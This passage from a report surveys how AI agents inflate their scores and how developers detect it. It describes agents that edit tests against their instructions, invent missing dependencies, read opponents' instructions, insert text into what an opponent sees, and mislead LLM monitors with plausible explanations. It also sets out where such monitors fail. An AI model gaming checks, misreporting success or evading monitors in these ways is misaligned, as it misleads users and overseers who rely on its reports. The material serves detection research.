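where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normally distributed values rises very slowly as their number grows.

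The measured peaks fitted this pattern well, even when random noise changed a third of the preferences. But for the smallest proxy, a formula with log M instead of √log M fitted almost equally well. Under either formula, more data brings diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences or train a chatbot, and they found each peak using the gold score, which a developer wouldn't have.

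The gold score also doesn't measure task success. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out the human raters' own errors, and they give the robot hand as an example. If the gold model scored conversations as an airline customer would, it would rate false confirmations highly, and even the agent with the highest gold score could be a bad one. Gao and colleagues also discuss collecting fresh ratings as the model changes. By their formula, this should reduce over-optimisation because the proxy keeps matching the raters' judgements, but it wouldn't correct the raters' own errors. Williams and colleagues collected fresh ratings in every round, but the simulated customers still couldn't see that the booking had failed.

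### Training for longer conversations

Chai, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, optimised its chatbot for user behaviour rather than ratings. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on signals such as whether the user carried on talking. The chatbot, based on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, wrote several replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest. In randomised tests with groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

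The study used real users, and retention is a better test than conversation length because people had to choose to return. But both measure engagement, and the study did not separately measure whether users were better off. This gap matters more for customer service than for entertainment, because an agent that never completes a booking can keep a customer talking for a long time.

### When training on satisfaction preserves success

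Some experiments found no conflict between satisfaction and success. Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017), in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, used simulated callers to train a telephone system for bus information. They compared two rewards that both subtracted a point for each turn. One added 20 points if the caller got the right information, and the other added 20 if estimated satisfaction was at least 4 out of 5. A program trained on experts' ratings of real calls estimated this satisfaction, which they call interaction quality, from records such as speech recognition results.

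| | Trained on success | Trained on estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 45.4% (± 9.5) | 56.3% (± 11.8) |
| Estimated satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average number of turns | 14.2 | 13.3 |

The difference in success wasn't significant. If the margins are 95% intervals, the difference is roughly between −4 and 26 points, so training on satisfaction probably didn't reduce success much. Both systems still performed poorly, and the same imperfect program scored satisfaction in both training and evaluation.

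The bus system had little opportunity to raise its score without helping callers, because it chose among actions such as asking for a departure place or confirming it and couldn't make up a persuasive answer. As with TOOT, misunderstandings lowered both satisfaction and the chance of a right answer. In earlier work by Ultes and colleagues, 84.5% of the calls that the measure classed as successful actually were. Training a language model with simulated users can also help real ones. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a reward that combined results on the task with an LLM judge's rating of the interaction. The reward also took later turns into account, so a clarifying question could raise it even if the question delayed the answer. In a test with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they needed fell by 10.4%. The participants wrote documents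 with the model's help, so, unlike the airline's customer, they could see the result before rating it.

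## Methods for detecting inflated scores

A higher score alone doesn't show that a system has improved. To check, a developer can compare the score with a second one, plant an opportunity to cheat, or read the record of what the system did. Most tests of these methods use agents that write code or build statistical models, because programs can easily check such work. There is less evidence on how well the methods work for chatbots and robots.

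### Comparing a public score with a held-out one

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested this comparison in *BAITBENCH* on agents that build prediction models. Each agent received a training table and a public test table, and wrote a program to predict a target from 50 columns of numbers. It could check its score on the public table after every attempt. Prasad and colleagues kept another table hidden from the agent. They generated all the data, so they could build in a shortcut that worked on the public table but not on the hidden one.

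In one task, several rows come from the same source, such as one user of a service, and the target is

y = part predictable from the columns + fixed offset for the source + noise

These parts account for about 40%, 40% and 20% of the target's variance. The offset can't be predicted from the columns, but the training table contains four rows from every source in the public table, so an agent can estimate it from those rows. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, a program that learns the predictable part perfectly has a typical error of √0.6, or 0.77, on both tables. A program that predicts the average of the source's four training targets has an error of about √(0.2 + 0.2/4), or 0.50, on the public table. On the hidden table, which contains only new sources, the best this program can do is guess the overall average, and its error rises to 1.

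In the second task, the training table contains near-copies of the public test rows with the same targets. In the third, the targets are coin flips, so no program can average more than 50% accuracy without cheating. The smallest public table has only 20 rows. Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that tries 20 sets of random guesses and keeps the best will average about 70% on that table, but 50% on the hidden one.

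Seven agents attempted each task ten times at each of three table sizes, with and without a warning against such shortcuts. Two LLM judges then read each program, the agent's log and both scores, and decided whether the agent had hacked the reward. The table compares their verdicts with the gap between public and hidden scores:

| Score | Verdict | Median gap | Runs that did worse on the hidden table |
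|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Reward hacking | 1.005 | 100% |
| Prediction error | Clean | 0.012 | 72.4% |
| Accuracy | Reward hacking | 25 points | 96.3% |
| Accuracy | Clean | 0.5 points | 69.4% |

Most clean runs also did slightly worse on the hidden table, since repeated tuning fits any program a little too closely to the public one. A developer should therefore look for unusually large gaps between the two scores. The judges had seen both scores, so the table doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but Prasad and colleagues knew in advance which shortcut would cause a large gap.

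On average, the judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs, from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. The rate was 82.5% in the task with shared sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. The warning lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4.

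These rates do not measure deliberate cheating, because without the warning no rule forbade looking up a source, and the judges were told to also count programs that reached a misleading score through ordinary optimisation. However, in 59.3% of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. Intent hardly matters to a buyer, because the score is inflated either way.

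#### What a held-out score misses

Held-out tests can't reveal a shortcut that also works on them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 programming problems and hid up to ten of each problem's tests. Three solutions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed every visible and hidden test with a rule of thumb that doesn't solve the problem in general, because the hidden tests happened to lack the cases where it fails. Similarly, the agent that does nothing would score just as well on hidden airline tasks if as many of them required leaving the database unchanged. For robots, a run without camera images can also help check how predictable the hidden test is.

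Honest attempts can also fail hidden tests. Three agents produced 14 solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Gabor and colleagues classified seven as reward hacking and three as rules of thumb. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case.

### Asking customers again

For the airline, the reservation plays the part of the hidden table. It could ask customers for a rating when the chat ends, and again after they have opened their booking. The closest test of this idea used PersonaCUABench's simulated users, who rated failed tasks lower once they had seen the result. Real customers may also become less satisfied for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as regretting the fare, so the airline should compare the fall for two agents. Here is an invented example:

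| Agent | Satisfied when the chat ends | Satisfied after checking the booking | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 78% | 74% | 4 points |
| New | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

The new agent scores higher on the first rating but lower on the second. The second question should go to a random sample of customers, because those with a wrong booking may be especially likely to reply.

An A/B test can also measure what customers do later. The airline could count how many of each agent's customers contact it again about the same booking, ask for a refund or complain within a month. Such events are rare, so the test needs many customers. Detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 10% to 11% takes about 15,000 customers per agent, for an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting the difference between 78% and 85% satisfaction takes about 500 per agent. A company that stops the test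 as soon as the difference in ratings is clear will have almost no evidence about repeat contacts.

Waiting to take a second measure doesn't help detect inflated scores if users never learn the truth, as when a chatbot has persuaded them of a conspiracy theory. For such conversations, someone other than the user has to check the claims and provide the second measure.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

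Developers can also give agents tasks that an honest agent must fail. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written task. For example, if the correct answer for one input is 2, the altered test might require 3. In another version, they kept the correct test and added a contradictory one. They told agents to follow the written task and to stop if the tests were wrong. An agent that passes must have departed from the written task, so developers don't need a judge to detect this.

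The researchers used 103 short programming problems and 349 bugs from large software projects. For the bugs, they also tested the original correct repair and an empty one, and removed any altered task that either repair passed.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible bug repairs with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with one altered test, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests against their instructions, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from other cases.

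The instructions greatly affected how often models cheated to pass contradictory tests. On short problems, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose instruction and 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% under the stricter instruction. On bug repairs, giving models an explicit way to give up and call for a human lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, though agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

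*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that prepare software to run. Each project needed a package the agent couldn't obtain. In a system called SetupX, the agent made the tests pass in all 16 runs when no rule forbade inventing a replacement, and in 15 of 24 runs when one did. SetupX recorded most of these runs as successes. In a simpler system that Matter built, a direct rule combined with a clear way to stop and report the problem prevented cheating in all 16 runs. The samples are small, but both studies suggest that some agents cheat partly because they have no acceptable way to report failure.

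An agent that passes an impossible task hasn't always behaved badly. Gabor and colleagues point out that the user may want the agent to correct a mistaken test, even if its instructions forbid it.

### Exploits with automatic records

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in tasks that agents could also complete honestly. Agents played text versions of games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship through software that also gave them access to files. In single-player games, the files included the solution, and some games had a bug in their rules. In two-player games, agents could read their opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

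For each exploit, Roth and colleagues wrote a function h(observation, action) that equals 1 if the agent's action uses the exploit and 0 otherwise. The software evaluates it after every action. Each run consisted of three games in a row, and the table shows the share of runs with at least one exploit for seven of the 12 models tested:

| Model | Opened the solution | Used the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text | Average |
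|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

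Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour with one exploit doesn't predict its behaviour with another. The published figures support this conclusion, with a correlation of 0.01 across the 12 models between the rates of opening the solution and using the bug. With so few models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.58.

In a separate experiment with three of the games, most models used the exploits more often as the games became harder. Zhong and colleagues instead found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy. Both results may be right, because honest play is less likely to succeed in a harder game, but nobody can pass an impossible task honestly. An agent may also need to understand the code well to find a way around its tests. In a series of ten Wordle games, models that had used the solution once almost always used it again, so ten games from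 one run are much weaker evidence than ten separate runs.

The automatic record reliably shows what an agent did, but not why. The instructions didn't forbid opening other files, so an agent might have opened the solution out of curiosity. The software also detects only the planted exploits, so an agent that used a different one would look honest.

### Do planted cases predict natural ones?

GPT-5's results from several tests show how much the setting matters:

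| Setting | Share of GPT-5's runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Impossible bug repairs, one altered test | 76% |
| Impossible bug repairs, contradictory tests | 54% |
| Impossible short problems, one altered test | 2.9% |
| Short problems whose tests reject some correct answers | 44% (4 of 9) |
| Short problems with fair tests | 0.7% (1 of 145) |
| METR's software and research tasks | 2.3% (18 of 789) |

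The first three figures come from Zhong and colleagues and the others from Gabor and colleagues, who took the last one from a METR report. The definitions differ, but no single number could describe this model's tendency to cheat. METR didn't plant exploits in its tasks, so the last figure is the closest to a natural rate. A developer who relied on the first figure would have overestimated that rate by a factor of more than thirty.

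Reward hacking can also be common on ordinary benchmarks. The post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that an LLM detector flagged 30% of recent models' solutions to GSO, a coding benchmark, as reward hacks. The detector's developers tuned it on hundreds of cases they checked by hand, but the figure still depends on its accuracy.

Planted tests don't even agree on which models cheat most. BAITBENCH and the games have four models in common:

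| Model | Prasad and colleagues | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

The rank correlation is zero. Four models are far too few to rule out a relationship, but a buyer looking for the most honest model would choose Kimi from the first column and GPT-5.4 from the second. Planted tests are more useful for comparing changes to one system, such as adding a way to stop, than for predicting how often it will cheat at a different job. A test planted in the buyer's own kind of task would probably predict that better.

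### Reading the runs

Reading an agent's full logs can reveal exploits that nobody planted. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used a language model to help search the logs of four benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks. They found that some agents had looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and that agents in the airline tasks sometimes paid with the wrong credit card.

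The logs also showed that one of the programs used to run agents on the airline tasks had leaked data. The leak, which the models did not cause, invalidated that program's results, and Kapoor and colleagues excluded them. The scores alone had not revealed the leak, even after an expensive set of runs.

People can't read thousands of long logs, so developers increasingly use LLM monitors to flag suspicious runs. The accuracy of these monitors varies widely. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 runs of agents using a command line, with and without the agents' written reasoning. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, log and result of 40 runs, but no information about how the scoring program worked.

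| Monitored runs | Cheating runs found | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues: short problems, GPT-5 as monitor | 83% | 1% |
| METR's tasks, as Gabor and colleagues report | 83% | 4.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues: impossible short problems | 86–89% | Uncertain |
| Zhong and colleagues: impossible bug repairs | 42–65% | Uncertain |
| *Terminal Wrench*: actions and reasoning | 82% | 5% |
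| *Terminal Wrench*: actions only | 44% | 5% |
| *BenchShield*: log and result | 35% | 62.5% |

The first row covers only 12 cheating runs. For the impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues also ran the monitors on the ordinary versions of those tasks. Most of the flagged runs they examined there were real cheating, so they could give only an upper limit for false alarms.

Monitors are less accurate when the task is complex or when they have less information. *BenchShield*'s monitor performed worse than chance, perhaps because a log shows what an agent tried but not whether the attempt affected the score. An agent's explanation can also mislead a monitor. When one agent made a program prefer an outdated setting, contrary to its task, the monitor accepted the agent's claim that this was for compatibility with older versions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive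 Analysis* (2026) found that monitors also relied too much on signs of user satisfaction in the log and often mistook deliberately hollow solutions for poor engineering.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested how well six monitors detect cheating in 5,021 responses from six public collections. Of the monitors that covered all the data, the two best classified about 93% of responses correctly. The four strongest monitors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long runs with tools than on the other responses, and they caught a smaller share of the cheating, by 25 to 28 points. Long runs with tools are the closest to what a booking agent does. The collections differ in other ways too, so tool use may not be the cause.

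#### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a monitor finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

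πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of cheating runs, s the share of them that the monitor finds, and f the share of honest runs it flags. The METR figures that Gabor and colleagues cite are a real example. With 2.3% cheating, 83% detection and 4.6% false alarms, about 30% of flags would be right.

The same monitor would look much better in a test where half the runs involve cheating, because about 95% of its flags would be correct. Many monitor test sets contain roughly equal numbers of runs with and without cheating, so a developer can't assume that the same share of flags will be correct in ordinary use.

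The flags are still useful if people review them. At five minutes per run, reading all 10,000 runs would take about 830 hours, and reading only the flagged ones would take about 56. But it would be a mistake to discard every flagged run or to report that 6.7% of runs involved cheating. A developer who knows the monitor's error rates can estimate the true share of cheating runs as (flagged share − f)/(s − f), which here gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. The estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, f. Assuming a rate of 4% would give an estimate of 3.1%, and assuming 6% would give 0.8%.

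A second monitor with the same error rates but independent errors would raise the share of correct flags to about 87%. Real monitors probably make many of the same mistakes, as GAUGE's judges did. A second monitor that checks different evidence, such as the database, should therefore help more than one that reads the same log.

Missed cases are harder to find. Only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged runs include cheating, so a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a better than even chance of finding none. Finding none would still be consistent with about 90 missed cases. Gabor and colleagues checked only some of their unflagged solutions, so their figures are lower limits on how often agents cheated.

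### What has been tested on chatbots and robots

For customer-service agents, Kapoor and colleagues' search of run logs is the most direct evidence that reading logs can reveal faults that a score misses. Comparing two measures also works. In GAUGE, raters liked the six-step agent, but the success check revealed its faults. Both studies used simulated customers.

Developers can also plant opportunities for an agent to falsely report success in chat, as Sethi and colleagues did with failing tools. In a booking test, a developer could make the tool return a normal-looking reply without changing the reservation, then count how often the agent confirms the change without checking it. The result would probably depend on the exact wording of the tool's reply, as it did in their experiment.

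Methods for detecting flattery and manipulation are less developed. Quan and colleagues' only examples of sycophancy are multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show how well their monitors would detect a chatbot that gradually wins over an insecure user. Standard sycophancy tests also missed much of the manipulation that models learned in Williams and colleagues' study. Any second measure for chatbots therefore needs to include the kinds of users the chatbot could exploit.

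None of the monitors or planted exploits described in this section involved a robot. The robot tests with moved objects serve much the same purpose as a hidden table, and replacing the target with an irrelevant object is close to planting an impossible task. Studies have measured the accuracy of LLM judges of robot videos, but mostly on whether they recognise failure, which is easier to define than cheating. A laboratory could ask a robot for a mug that isn't there and check whether it reports success. This test would need no LLM judge, because someone in the room would know the mug was missing.

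### Publishing the counting rule

Once a developer finds cheating, somebody has to decide how it affects the score. Much can depend on this decision, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

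METR (2026) found more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibits. The estimate depended on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
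| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people up to a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task METR tested.

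The rule for scoring cheating runs also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer reports that under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If its cheating runs had counted as successes, Sol's estimate would have been far higher than either. METR considers none of its three estimates for Sol robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. All three estimates treat undetected cheating as success, so they depend on how much of the cheating METR detected.

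The same choice can reverse the order of two booking agents. Suppose each attempts 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 50 | 60 |
| Honest failures | 20 | 40 |
| Cheating runs | 30 | 0 |
| Success rate, cheating counted as failure | 50% | 60% |
| Success rate, cheating left out | 71% | 60% |
| Success rate, cheating counted as success | 80% | 60% |

An airline should choose B if A would cheat as often with real customers, because A would then make only 50 real bookings. A researcher who wants to know what A could do under closer supervision can conclude only that it might complete between 50 and 80 of these tasks honestly. A published rate of 71% is of little use to either of them without the first three rows, a definition of cheating, and the method used to detect it.
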